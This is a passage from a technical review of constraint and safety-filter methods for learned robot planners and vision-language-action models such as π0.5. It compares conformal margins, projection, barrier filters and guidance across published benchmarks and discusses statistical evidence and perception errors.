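The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new rollout is exchangeable with the other n, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined order. It is therefore among the k lowest with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

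A 99 percent guarantee requires at least 99 calibration rollouts. With 99 rollouts, k is 99, so q is the largest score. With 98, k is still 99, but there is no 99th score, so no finite margin gives the guarantee. A 99.9 percent guarantee requires at least 999 rollouts.

The ranking assumes that the rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and any of them could equally well have been the new one. Successive moments of one rollout are usually not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so the method scores whole rollouts. A new obstacle breaks exchangeability if it leads the robot into manoeuvres that were absent from the calibration rollouts. Adding the margin can also break it, because the planner then produces different plans. It is safer to fix the margin first and then record fresh rollouts to test whether it is large enough.

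Römer and colleagues estimated their margin of 0.025 from 100 rollouts. If this was the largest error they saw, the ranking argument would give a 99 percent guarantee that the margin covers the error in one more rollout of the same kind. But they recorded those rollouts without constraints and then used the margin with constraints, so the argument doesn't apply directly.

The 99 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets and situations. A margin calibrated on 99 rollouts has about a 5 percent chance of covering less than 97 percent of new rollouts. Coverage may be lower still in a difficult scene, even if the average is correct.

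Jiankai Sun and colleagues applied conformal prediction to diffusion planning in 2023. Their method, PlanCP, calibrates on expert trajectories and surrounds the diffusion model's prediction with a region that has a chosen coverage probability. They also added a quantile term to the training loss to make the predictions more reliable. The region describes uncertainty about the trajectory, so a planner still has to keep all of it clear of obstacles.

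Experiments without a calibrated margin also provide statistical evidence. If a method has no violations in 100 independent rollouts, its true violation rate could still be as high as 3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

### Risk over many replannings

A small risk per plan can become a large risk per rollout. If each replanning has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a violation and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 replannings is

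1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. A robot that replans ten times per second reaches 1,000 replannings in 100 seconds. If the failures tend to occur together, the risk is lower, and it could be as low as 0.1 percent if they always coincided. Without any assumption about dependence, the only general limit is the sum of the individual risks, which is 100 percent here.

Keeping the summed failure probability below 1 percent limits each replanning to a 0.001 percent chance of failure. A separate conformal guarantee at that level would need at least 99,999 calibration examples. Calibrating on whole rollouts needs only 99 examples for a 1 percent risk per rollout, but the risk accumulates, and 100 independent rollouts have a 63 percent chance of at least one violation.

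The filter of Park and colleagues stores a backup plan, so repeated failed searches delay the task without increasing the risk of a collision. The remaining risk comes from errors in the dynamics model or in the backup plan.

### Guarantees by mechanism

The table assumes that the system knows the constraint correctly and that the margins cover the gaps between checked moments.

| Mechanism | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Error in the learned score | Solver error or finite steps | Error in the dynamics model |
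|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | None | – | Can cause violations | Can cause violations | Can cause violations |
| Projection of the finished plan | Safe plan | A safe plan exists and the solver finds it | Plan stays safe | Can break the guarantee; a check detects this | Rollout can be unsafe |
| Barrier functions during sampling | Safe planned points | Program always has a solution; continuous sampling | Points stay safe | Can break the guarantee | Rollout can be unsafe |
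| Rejection | Safe plan from the restricted learned distribution | Exact checker; a draw passes before the limit | Plan stays safe, distribution shifts | Finite steps shift the distribution | Rollout can be unsafe |
| PolyFlow | Safe plan | Polytope; safe starting sample; new training | Plan stays safe, distribution shifts | Plan stays safe, distribution shifts | Limits on actions hold; limits on states can fail |
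| ConicFlow | Bounded violation in the finished sample | Affine flow; convex constraints; room to spare | Bound applies to the learned flow | Violation shrinks as 1/√K | Rollout can be unsafe |
| SAD-Flower | Safe plan that fits the dynamics model and action limits | Program always has a solution; continuous sampling | Plan stays safe | Can break the guarantee | Rollout needs a margin for the whole plan |
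| DPCC with a margin | Safe rollout | Replanning after every action; a plan found every time | Rollout stays safe | Breaks the guarantee if no valid plan is found | Absorbed up to the one-step margin |
| Shield with a stored backup | Safe rollout | Valid backup at the start; accurate model | Rollout stays safe | Robot follows the backup if a search fails | Can break the guarantee without a sufficient margin |
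| Conformal margin | Safe rollout with a chosen probability | Exchangeable rollouts; every plan keeps the margin | Covered if present during calibration | Covered only if the plan still keeps the margin | Covered if present during calibration |

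## The cost in task success, plausibility and computing time

A method can guarantee a safe plan and still make the robot fail at its task or wait minutes before it moves. Two research groups measured these effects in 2026, each by running several methods on the same trained planners. Giaretta and colleagues compared their own method, DiRecT, with guidance, projection, Lagrange multipliers and SafeDiffuser. Bhattacharya and colleagues compared theirs, CS-Pi, with guidance, Trust Sampling, rejection, projection, SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher. Neither group tested the other's method.

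### Safe plans and unsafe rollouts in a maze

Giaretta and colleagues used the maze from the SafeDiffuser experiments, where a ball has to reach a corner. They tested a broad and a narrow arrangement of the added obstacles. For each method, they generated 100 plans of 384 time steps from the same start to the same goal. They then used a simple feedback controller to make the ball follow each plan. To make the plans easier to follow, they also fitted a linear model of the ball's motion to almost 4 million recorded steps and built it into every constrained method.

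In each cell, the first number is for the broad maze and the second is for the narrow one. A rollout is safe if it never enters an obstacle, whether or not the ball reaches the goal.

| | Safe plans (%) | Safe rollouts (%) | Score | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no constraints | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1.60 / 1.60 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Guidance | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 1.59 / 1.62 | 3.6 / 3.6 |
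| Projection during sampling | 100 / 42 | 22 / 78 | 1.12 / 0.16 | 46 / 113 |
| Primal-dual | 100 / 91 | 17 / 0 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 6.0 / 5.2 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | −0.01 / 0.16 | 5.7 / 6.0 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 100 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 1.19 / 0.74 | 149 / 510 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100 / 76 | 52 / 37 | 0.91 / 1.16 | 487 / 1,424 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 100 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 1.22 / 0.73 | 129 / 385 |
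| DiRecT | 100 / 100 | 97 / 94 | 1.50 / 1.62 | 18 / 98 |

In the broad maze, projection, the primal-dual method and all three SafeDiffuser variants produced only safe plans, yet between 48 and 96 percent of their rollouts hit an obstacle. Giaretta and colleagues explain that these plans departed from the training data and often ran through the maze walls. The constraints covered the new obstacles but apparently not the walls, which the planner had learned only from the demonstrations. A ball that runs into a wall falls behind its plan, and the controller may then pull it through an obstacle. An implausible plan can therefore satisfy every stated constraint and still be unsafe to execute.

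The safety rate can also be misleading on its own. In the narrow maze, projection made only 42 percent of the plans safe, but 78 percent of its rollouts avoided the obstacles. Projection's score of 0.16 suggests that the ball often got stuck before it reached either the obstacles or the goal.

DiRecT's lead is much too large to be due to chance. However, all the plans connect the same two points, so the test covers only two planning problems, each sampled 100 times.

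### Frequent replanning and several robots

In a second test, a simulated robot arm had to move its gripper past six pillars. Giaretta and colleagues took the task from D3IL, a set of manipulation tasks with human demonstrations, then widened one pillar and added two forbidden regions. Each plan covered 16 time steps, and the robot carried out 4 of them before replanning. The table gives results for 100 rollouts from the same starting position.

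| | Safe rollouts | Task success | Seconds per plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 6% | 96% | 0.2 |
| Guidance | 88% | 98% | 6.6 |
| Projection during sampling | 77% | 97% | 1.4 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 22% | 84% | 4.2 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 37% | 82% | 18.9 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 100% | 0.7 |

Guidance did far better here than in the maze, probably because the plans were short and the robot could correct errors by replanning. But in the similar test by Römer and colleagues, which used different forbidden areas, guidance reached a safe success rate of at most 13 percent. Its performance evidently depends heavily on the constraint and the implementation.

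The third test involved 4 to 20 robots that had to avoid each other and keep to a speed limit. The planner had learned from the paths of single robots. The researchers generated 128 candidate plans for each of 100 starting arrangements. They also tested projecting the finished plans once, which the maze test did not include. The table shows results for a map where the robots circle a central block.

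| | Safe candidates, final projection | Safe candidates, DiRecT | Seconds, final projection | Seconds, DiRecT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 robots, medium speed limit | 98.1% | 100.0% | 3.5 | 40.3 |
| 8 robots, low speed limit | 30.9% | 100.0% | 3.5 | 40.4 |
| 20 robots, medium speed limit | 49.9% | 100.0% | 10.4 | 126.8 |
| 20 robots, low speed limit | 0.0% | 95.2% | 10.4 | 126.8 |

With 8 robots and a medium speed limit, a final projection worked almost as well as DiRecT in less than a tenth of the time. As the problem became harder, the solver could no longer repair a finished plan in one attempt, and correcting the plan during sampling worked much better. Since a robot team needs only one safe plan, a few safe candidates out of 128 may be enough. In the hardest case in the table, DiRecT found at least one safe plan for all 100 starting arrangements, while final projection did so for only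 one arrangement.

On this map, both methods preserved the learned traffic pattern equally well, so the extra computation improved safety without a measurable gain in plausibility.

### Why a safe arm can miss the object

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared the methods on their 2D Avoidance navigation task, which has six obstacle layouts, and on the shelf and floating-sphere tasks. In the shelf task, the arm has to pick up a 4-centimetre cube and place it on a table. The results table gives safe success rates in percent.

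| | 2D Avoidance | Shelf | 10 spheres | 16 spheres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 5.2 | 3.3 | 8.9 | 0.8 |
| Guidance | 67.2 | 32.0 | 23.6 | 4.7 |
| Trust Sampling | 34.9 | 53.3 | 77.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection | 79.4 | 34.7 | 56.7 | 14.1 |
| Projection of the finished plan | 99.8 | 55.3 | 88.2 | 62.1 |
| SafeDiffuser | 100.0 | 13.3 | 36.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 45.2 | 44.7 | 61.8 | 21.9 |
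| CS-Pi | 99.0 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 91.8 |

In 2D Avoidance, any collision-free route to the goal counts as a success, however unusual. Projection can therefore succeed in 99.8 percent of rollouts while producing some plans that the policy would almost never generate.

The shelf task requires more precision, because the gripper must end up around a small cube. Guidance collided in 0.7 percent of rollouts but reached the cube in only 32 percent. Projection collided in 6 percent and reached the cube in 58.7 percent. Both methods moved the arm away from the obstacles, and often away from the cube too. CS-Pi reached the cube in 84.7 percent of rollouts, because it runs the policy again after each projection and can therefore recover a complete reaching motion.

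CS-Pi could fall back on a final projection, an advantage that guidance, Trust Sampling and rejection lacked. Without this step, its safe success fell to 74.0 percent on the shelf and 69.9 percent with 16 spheres. It still beat the projection method, but its lead with 16 spheres shrank from 30 points to 8.

The shelf result also varied between evaluations. Four repeats with the same k averaged 75.8 percent, and the lowest was 70.7. With 150 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for projection's 55.3 percent runs from about 47 to 63, so CS-Pi probably does lead on the shelf task, but by less than in the headline figures.

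### What log-likelihood measures

In 2D Avoidance, Bhattacharya and colleagues found an average log-likelihood of 1.66 without constraints, 1.53 for CS-Pi and −85.89 for projection. Projection's low average does not mean that its typical plan was implausible, since 64 percent of its rollouts stayed entirely within the region covered by the demonstrations, compared with 80 percent for the unconstrained policy and 86 percent for CS-Pi.

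The average is so low because log-likelihood has no lower limit. If 99 percent of action chunks scored 1.66 and the other 1 percent scored −8,750, the average would be about −86. A few extreme plans can still matter for safety, but the average doesn't show how common they are.

On the shelf task, CS-Pi had a higher mean log-likelihood than the unconstrained policy (17.96 versus 15.02) but a slightly lower median (9.68 versus 10.00). Projection's median was lower still, at 8.45. The evidence supports the claim that CS-Pi's typical actions are about as plausible as the policy's, but not that they are more plausible.

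A high log-likelihood can also mean that a method changed very little. In another test, an arm had to reach a point while preferably keeping its gripper facing down. Trust Sampling kept almost the same log-likelihood as the unmodified policy, 13.44 against 13.46, but met both goals in 1.1 percent of 90 rollouts. CS-Pi had a lower log-likelihood, 10.21, but succeeded in 65.6 percent, while guidance succeeded in at most 6.7 percent. With CS-Pi, the gripper moved as smoothly as before, but the peak acceleration of the joints was about 14 times higher, which log-likelihood alone does not measure.

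### When a constraint raises task success

Constraints sometimes improve performance on the original task. In the D3IL test, a collision with a pillar ended the rollout, so preventing collisions also prevented failures. DiRecT raised task success from 96 to 100 percent in this way.

The cause is less clear on the shelf, where CS-Pi reached the cube in 84.7 percent of rollouts and the unconstrained policy in 75.3 percent. Collisions can't have stopped the unconstrained arm often, since it collided in 80 percent of rollouts and still reached the cube in most of them. Part of the gain may come from running the policy a second time. Adding noise to a plan and denoising it again tends to move it towards common, well-practised behaviour. When Bhattacharya and colleagues did this once to samples without any constraint, the share that stayed entirely within the demonstrated region rose by up to 7.5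 percentage points.

How well the plans perform also depends on how tight the constraint is. On one of the multi-robot maps, robots should move left along one corridor and right along another. With 4 robots, the score for following this pattern was 0.960 without constraints, 0.981 under DiRecT with a high speed limit, and 0.835 under DiRecT with a low one.

Some constraints can be enforced with almost no loss in task score. In PushT, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target, the unconstrained policy broke a new speed limit in about a third of samples. DiRecT met the limit in every sample and scored 0.924 on the task, compared with 0.928 for the unconstrained policy.

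### Conflicting results for SafeDiffuser

Xiao and colleagues reported that SafeDiffuser met every constraint in their experiments. Others who tested it got very different results. One such test appears in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026), which introduces a planner that uses a graph of possible routes. The ranges in the table cover the three SafeDiffuser variants.

| Test | Safe plans | Safe rollouts |
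|---|---|---|
| Maze, Xiao and colleagues | All | Not reported |
| Maze, *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* | All | 36% safe and successful |
| Broad maze, Giaretta and colleagues | 100% | 4–52% |
| Narrow maze, Giaretta and colleagues | 0–76% | 0–37% |
| D3IL, Giaretta and colleagues | Not reported | 22–37% |
| 2D Avoidance, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Not reported | 100% safe and successful |
| Shelf, Bhattacharya and colleagues | Not reported | 13% safe and successful |

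Much of the conflict disappears when plans and rollouts are considered separately. Xiao and colleagues measured their scores on the moving robot, but their safety figures probably describe the planned points. For two of the variants, the lowest constraint value they report is 0.010, exactly the safety margin. Such a match is likely for planned points but not for a moving robot. For plans, most of the maze results agree. Zhang and colleagues also found that SafeDiffuser's planned paths in a maze fully satisfied the constraint.

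SafeDiffuser's rollouts fail for reasons that the constraint value doesn't measure. In *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, 40 percent of its rollouts failed by hitting a maze wall and 23 percent by hitting an added obstacle. *Safe Planning for Black-Box Systems via MAP Inference with Truncated Diffusion Priors* (2026) attributes similar problems to local traps. In that paper's maze test, SafeDiffuser's path went in the right direction overall but was distorted in places and passed through walls.

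Giaretta and colleagues also added a model of the ball's motion, which SafeDiffuser's original program lacks, and required the plan to obey it exactly at all 384 time steps. They used a general-purpose solver limited to 200 iterations, which often failed to find a feasible plan in the narrow maze. The robust variant's 0 percent there may therefore reflect the solver and the added constraint as much as SafeDiffuser itself. The broad-maze results don't have this problem, since every plan there was safe.

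SafeDiffuser probably did so well in 2D Avoidance because the obstacle geometry is simple. The plan consists of velocities for a point, which can follow it closely, and the distance to an obstacle is easy to compute. For a seven-joint arm, the constraint depends on the position of every link, and a small change in the joint angles can affect it in complicated ways, so SafeDiffuser's linear approximation of the constraint is less accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues report that a few of SafeDiffuser's samples on the arm tasks diverged to extreme values, which can happen when the approximation is poor.

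Tuning may also contribute. In their test with two routes, one of them blocked, Bhattacharya and colleagues tried 3 settings for SafeDiffuser, 27 for CS-Pi and 577 for SafeFlowMatcher. For the shelf task, they published detailed sweeps for CS-Pi and Trust Sampling but none for SafeDiffuser. Giaretta and colleagues rescaled SafeDiffuser's original settings to suit their diffusion model.

None of these papers separates the effects of the motion model, the solver, the geometry and the tuning. A clearer test would run the original SafeDiffuser with and without the motion model in the same maze, include the walls in the constraints, and report the safety of both plans and rollouts.

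### Computing time

Rejection needed by far the most network evaluations. In 2D Avoidance, it used 73,921 per rollout, about 260 times as many as CS-Pi's 283, and still failed in a fifth of rollouts. Huang and colleagues also found that drawing a batch of plans and discarding the unsafe ones left some violations under constraints absent from training.

For the other methods, the number of network evaluations is a poor guide to the waiting time because it doesn't include computing gradients and solving optimisation problems. The table shows this for one rollout of the shelf task.

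| | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 240 | 4.6 |
| Guidance | 240 | 22 |
| Projection | 240 | 49 |
| CS-Pi | 271 | 76 |
| Trust Sampling | 1,104 | 90 |
| SafeDiffuser | 240 | 164 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 432 | 167 |

CS-Pi needed 13 percent more evaluations than projection but took 55 percent more time. With simpler constraints, the differences in time are small in absolute terms. In 2D Avoidance, projection took 0.08 seconds per rollout and CS-Pi took 0.13 seconds.

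Computing times from different papers are hard to compare. To produce one maze plan, SafeDiffuser took less than 2 seconds with Xiao and colleagues' closed-form solution, 41 seconds in the tests reported in *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser*, and up to 24 minutes with Giaretta and colleagues' motion model and solver. Giaretta and colleagues also ran SafeDiffuser for 256 denoising steps, compared with 32 for DiRecT, which applied the constraints only in the last 16. Part of DiRecT's speed advantage therefore comes from its shorter schedule.

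### Tests by the developers of competing methods

Other methods besides SafeDiffuser also did worse in a competitor's test. The multiplier methods nearly satisfied the constraints in Zhang and colleagues' tests. In Giaretta and colleagues' D3IL test, however, the primal-dual version became so unstable that some of its plans caused simulator errors, although the researchers say they tuned it as well as they could. SafeFlowMatcher avoided every obstacle in its developers' maze but never reached the goal safely in two of the 2D Avoidance layouts.

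These differences can arise without unfair testing, because researchers know their own method best and tend to choose tasks that show the problem it solves. For example, DiRecT performs well when a plan must satisfy many constraints at once, and CS-Pi performs well when the robot must recover a learned skill after avoiding an obstacle.

No independent benchmark appears to compare all these mechanisms on the same planners with equal tuning effort. Such a benchmark would need to cover many different starts and goals and report both safe success in rollouts and time per plan. The existing tests are good evidence that safe plans often lead to failed rollouts, because several groups found this with different implementations. The evidence about which method is best is much weaker, because each ranking comes from a group that included its own method in the comparison.

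## Robot foundation models under added constraints

Most planners in these comparisons learned only one task. A vision-language-action model is much larger. It maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions and can attempt many tasks in many places, so its developers can't know in advance which obstacles it will encounter.

### How π0.5 produces actions

Most of the experiments below use π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Agarwal (2026) describes how it works in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*:

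1. A vision-language network converts the camera images and the instruction into a sequence of internal vectors, called the prefix.
2. A second network, the action expert, turns random noise into actions by flow matching. It uses the prefix at every step, but the model computes the prefix only once per chunk.
3. After ten steps, the noise has become a chunk of actions. In the version for the LIBERO set of simulated tasks, the robot carries out ten actions before the model computes a new chunk from fresh images.

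Training on many tasks did not teach π0.5 to avoid obstacles. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LIBERO-Safety*, a simulated benchmark in which any collision ends the episode. Without further training, it succeeded in 0.7 percent of episodes and collided in 75.7 percent. After training on demonstrations without obstacles, it still collided in 60.3 percent. The researchers also trained it on their own set of 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. In the hardest tests of moving around a hand that holds an object, it then succeeded in 51.3 percent of episodes and collided in 10 percent.

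Constraints are also harder to state for such a model. It receives images, whereas a projection or a barrier function needs the positions and shapes of obstacles. Whether an object is an obstacle also depends on the instruction. The arm may have to avoid a mug in one task and pick it up in the next. Writing the rule into the instruction is unreliable. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) report in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that explicit safety rules can have little effect on the actions such models generate.

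### Gradient fields during denoising

Song, Le and colleagues (2026) apply guidance to these models in *OmniGuide*. At each denoising step, their method computes the clean estimate of the action chunk and uses a model of the robot to convert it into a path through space. A depth camera or a 3D reconstruction network supplies the obstacles. For a point on the path at distance d from the nearest obstacle, the cost is

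C = −log d

within a set range and zero beyond it. Its gradient has size 1/d, so the push is ten times stronger at 1 centimetre than at 10. The logarithm is undefined inside an obstacle, and the method assumes that the estimated path rarely goes there. OmniGuide also draws several starting noises, denoises each one roughly, and continues with the one that leads to the lowest cost.

The same framework can attract the gripper to a target that a separate vision-language model locates in the image. Across their experiments, Song and colleagues report that task success rose from 28.7 to 82.4 percent and collision-free episodes from 7 to 81 percent. In an ablation, choosing the starting noise reduced collisions by 18 percent, guidance during denoising by 34 percent, and both together by 46 percent. Very strong guidance lowered task success because it conflicted with the model's own objective.

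On a real arm, OmniGuide did better than an optimiser that repaired the finished trajectory. The optimiser struggled when the original trajectory was badly unsafe. However, OmniGuide is a guidance method, so it doesn't guarantee that the constraints are met, and users have to set its strength by hand.

### A barrier filter on each action

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the denoising unchanged and filters the model's output. Its system, AEGIS, uses a vision-language model to identify the most critical obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth measurements give a cloud of points on its surface. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around these points and places another around the gripper. Before the robot executes each action, AEGIS changes it as little as possible to satisfy a barrier condition on the distance between the two ellipsoids.

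The researchers built a benchmark called SafeLIBERO, with obstacles close to the target or in the arm's path. Across 1,600 episodes, AEGIS raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 percent and task success from 57.8 to 67.5 percent. Success rose partly because, without AEGIS, the arm often knocked over an obstacle, which then hid the target. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3 to 46.3 percent.

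Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle if AEGIS has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it, yet 31 percent of episodes included a collision. AEGIS can violate the second condition because it discards the farthest 20 percent of the measured points to remove outliers. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to such perception errors, and some to parts of the arm that the filter does not guard.

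*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) moves the barrier condition into the flow-matching process, as SafeFlowMatcher does for smaller planners.

### A filter on the whole chunk

Correcting actions one at a time can make the arm jitter. Cui and colleagues therefore filter the complete chunk in one optimisation. Let uₖ be the filtered actions, ūₖ the model's original actions, and hₖ the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance. Their filter minimises

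Σ ‖uₖ − ūₖ‖² + λ Σ ‖uₖ − uₖ₋₁‖² + ρ Σ ξₖ

subject to hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ) hₖ − ξₖ and ξₖ ≥ 0

The first term keeps the chunk close to the original, and the second keeps it smooth. If every ξₖ is zero and γ lies between 0 and 1, the clearance may shrink by at most the fraction γ per step, so it never becomes negative. But ξₖ is a slack variable, so the filter can allow a collision if avoiding it would require too large or too abrupt a change.

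The evidence for this filter is one real-world demonstration. A robot using π0, the predecessor of π0.5, had to move a bowl onto a plate with a fragile bottle in the way. The robot knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter. Cui and colleagues report no success or collision rates.

### Guarding the arm around moving objects

A robot's forearm can knock over a glass that its gripper avoided. Agarwal extends AEGIS by placing five ellipsoids over the gripper, wrist and forearm, each with its own barrier condition in the same quadratic program. The system fits the obstacle's ellipsoid once, at the start. Every five control steps, it tracks points in the camera image to estimate how far the obstacle has moved, then shifts the ellipsoid by that amount. This assumes that the obstacle stays at the same height and does not rotate much.

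Across six simulated conditions, five with a moving obstacle, the new shield reduced collisions from 65.6 to 27.3 percent of episodes and raised the safe success rate from 29.4 to 50.4 percent. AEGIS collided in 35.7 percent of the same episodes and had a safe success rate of 44.9 percent, which was not significantly lower than the new shield's.

In tests on a small real arm, the arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 runs with the shield and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the task in 11 runs with the shield and 13 without it.

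The guarantee covers only a stationary obstacle with exactly known geometry. If the quadratic program has no solution, the system executes the model's original action, so the robot is unprotected in the most difficult situations. A stored braking plan would be a better fallback.

| | What it changes | Collision-free episodes | Task success | Added computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuide | Every denoising step | 7.0% → 81.0% | 28.7% → 82.4% | Control rate falls from 30 to about 15 per second |
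| AEGIS | Each action | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.4 ms per action |
| Chunk-level filter | Each chunk | One demonstration | One demonstration | Not reported |
| Five-ellipsoid shield | Each action | 34.4% → 72.7% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2 ms per action |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods from the table, and the times for the two action filters exclude perception. The AEGIS result appears reproducible. When Agarwal ran its published code on SafeLIBERO with a different vision-language model, the robot collided in 30.8 percent of episodes, almost the same rate as in the original test.

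### CS-Pi on a real arm

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested CS-Pi with π0.5 on a real seven-joint arm. CS-Pi projects a plan, adds noise and runs the policy again. The robot had to pick up an apple and put it on a blue plate without touching the obstacles. They ran each method 10 times in each of two layouts.

| | Safe successes in 20 runs | Safe success rate | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
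| No constraints | 2 | 10% | 0.069 |
| Trust Sampling | 4 | 20% | 0.135 |
| Guidance | 5 | 25% | 0.139 |
| Projection | 8 | 40% | 0.099 |
| CS-Pi | 11 | 55% | 0.143 |

Twenty runs are enough to show that CS-Pi improves on the unconstrained policy. If the two were equally good, a difference this large would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But twenty runs are far too few to show that CS-Pi is better than projection. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is 32 to 77 percent for CS-Pi and 19 to 64 percent for projection. Two equally good methods would differ by at least three successes in about half of such trials. If the true success rates were 40 and 55 percent, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference would require about 170 runs per method.

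CS-Pi also came first and projection second in the larger simulated shelf test, which makes a real advantage more likely. But the trial used only two layouts, so it is weak evidence about other obstacles or tasks. The error ranges for the log-likelihoods of CS-Pi's and projection's actions also overlapped, so the trial does not show that CS-Pi's actions were more plausible.

### Training for the states that filters cause

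Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes raised the arm to heights rare in the training data, and the model then behaved erratically and failed the task. Agarwal measured a similar effect on SafeLIBERO. With the five-ellipsoid shield, the share of episodes that avoided the obstacle but failed the task rose from 1.5 to 21.9 percent.

PACS, described earlier, avoids unfamiliar states by braking along the planned path, but it can't go around an obstacle that stays in the way. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) introduce InteR-VLA, which lets the filter push the arm off its path and trains the model on more varied demonstrations so that it can continue from the arm's new position.

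Let p₀ be the distribution of states in ordinary demonstrations, p_v the distribution in the varied ones, and p_S the distribution of states that the robot reaches with the filter. If a share β of the training data is varied, the training distribution is (1 − β)p₀ + βp_v. The total variation distance TV, which adds up the differences between two distributions, then satisfies

TV((1 − β)p₀ + βp_v, p_S) ≤ (1 − β) TV(p₀, p_S) + β TV(p_v, p_S)

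If the varied demonstrations are closer to p_S than the ordinary ones, adding them brings the training data closer to p_S. This condition is hard to verify because nobody knows p_S when recording the demonstrations. The proof also treats p_S as fixed, although retraining changes the model's actions and therefore the states it reaches.

The experiments provide stronger support. A real robot arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer while an obstacle blocked the direct path in every trial. Each model trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of the type listed in the table. "Varied paths" demonstrations were curved or shifted sideways, with no obstacle present. "Avoidance" demonstrations went over or around an obstacle. GR00T N1.5 is a similar model from Nvidia. The table shows safe success rates over 20 rollouts.

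| | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no filter | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary, filter | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths, filter | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Avoidance, filter | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

π0.5's gains are much too large to be due to chance, even with 20 rollouts. They also don't come from additional data, since every row used the same number of demonstrations. Demonstrations with varied paths worked nearly as well as avoidance demonstrations and don't require knowing the obstacle in advance. The benefit also carried over between tasks. Adding avoidance demonstrations from the sponge task to ordinary drawer demonstrations raised π0.5's safe success rate on the drawer task from 5 to 65 percent.

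The filter was still necessary. Without it, the π0.5 model trained on varied paths avoided collisions in 80 percent of sponge rollouts, and the one trained on avoidance did so in 65 percent. When the obstacles were unlike those in training, these rates fell to 50 and 35 percent. With the filter, no rollout in either test had a collision. The filter did much better here than in SafeLIBERO, probably because a single obstacle in plain view is easier to locate and because SafeLIBERO counts any displacement of more than 1 millimetre as a collision.

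InteR-VLA does require retraining, but a team can do it once instead of for every new obstacle.

### When the safe set is wrong

All these methods estimate a safe set Ŝ from images. A proof can show that the plan lies in Ŝ, but this guarantees safety only if Ŝ contains no unsafe plans, which no theorem about the sampler or the filter can establish.

In the one-number example, a small perception error can cause many collisions. Suppose the camera misses part of the narrow obstacle's right side and reports that the obstacle ends at −0.7 instead of −0.5. Nine plans in ten still go left, near −1. Projection moves most of these to −0.7, the nearest point that appears safe, and about 76 percent of all plans end in a collision even though they pass the check. With rejection, only about 1 percent of the accepted plans collide, because the planner rarely produces offsets between −0.7 and −0.5. Projection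 is more vulnerable because it places plans at the estimated edge of the obstacle, where even a small error in the edge's position can cause a collision.

A margin of 0.2 would fix this example. In general, a margin works if it is at least as large as the error in the obstacle's position and size. Agarwal measured a typical error of 2.1 centimetres in the position of the fitted ellipsoid. Deliberately shifting the ellipsoid by 2.5 centimetres preserved 92 percent of the shield's reduction in collisions, and shifting it by 5 centimetres preserved 73 percent. When the obstacle moved 5 centimetres but the ellipsoid did not, only 28 percent of the reduction remained.

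Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated the obstacle boxes once per rollout, so their method does not protect against obstacles that move later. Running the detector repeatedly could account for this movement, but in Agarwal's test with a stationary obstacle, it raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points compared with a single estimate, because the fitted shape changed from one image to the next.

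A safety margin cannot help if the system applies it to the wrong object. In 6 of 624 of Agarwal's simulated episodes, the vision-language model gave the obstacle a plausible but incorrect name, and the system guarded the wrong object as a result. These errors were not visible in the overall collision rate, which was the same as with the correct name.

Better perception would not prevent every collision. In one moving-obstacle test with Agarwal's shield, the arm collided in 22.4 percent of episodes using camera estimates and still collided in 18.4 percent using the obstacle's exact shape and motion. The remaining causes may include unguarded parts of the arm, obstacle movement between updates, and differences between commanded and actual joint motion.

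### Finding the target in the model's attention

In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a filter that identifies obstacles without anyone having to name them. They found that a few of π0.5's attention heads (components that weight different parts of the input) concentrate on the object the arm is about to approach. KNOWS reads one of these heads at every control step. It adds up the attention on each object over recent images and divides by the object's visible area, so that large objects don't score higher merely because of their size. KNOWS treats the highest-scoring object as the target and all the others as obstacles. If the target's lead is too small, it treats every object as an obstacle.

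Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds. The complete filter, including object tracking, takes 49 milliseconds, just within the 50 available for each action. Park and colleagues compared it with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start but never updated that position. The table shows their results averaged over four groups of SafeLIBERO tasks.

| | Collisions, static obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Safe success, moving obstacles |
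|---|---|---|---|
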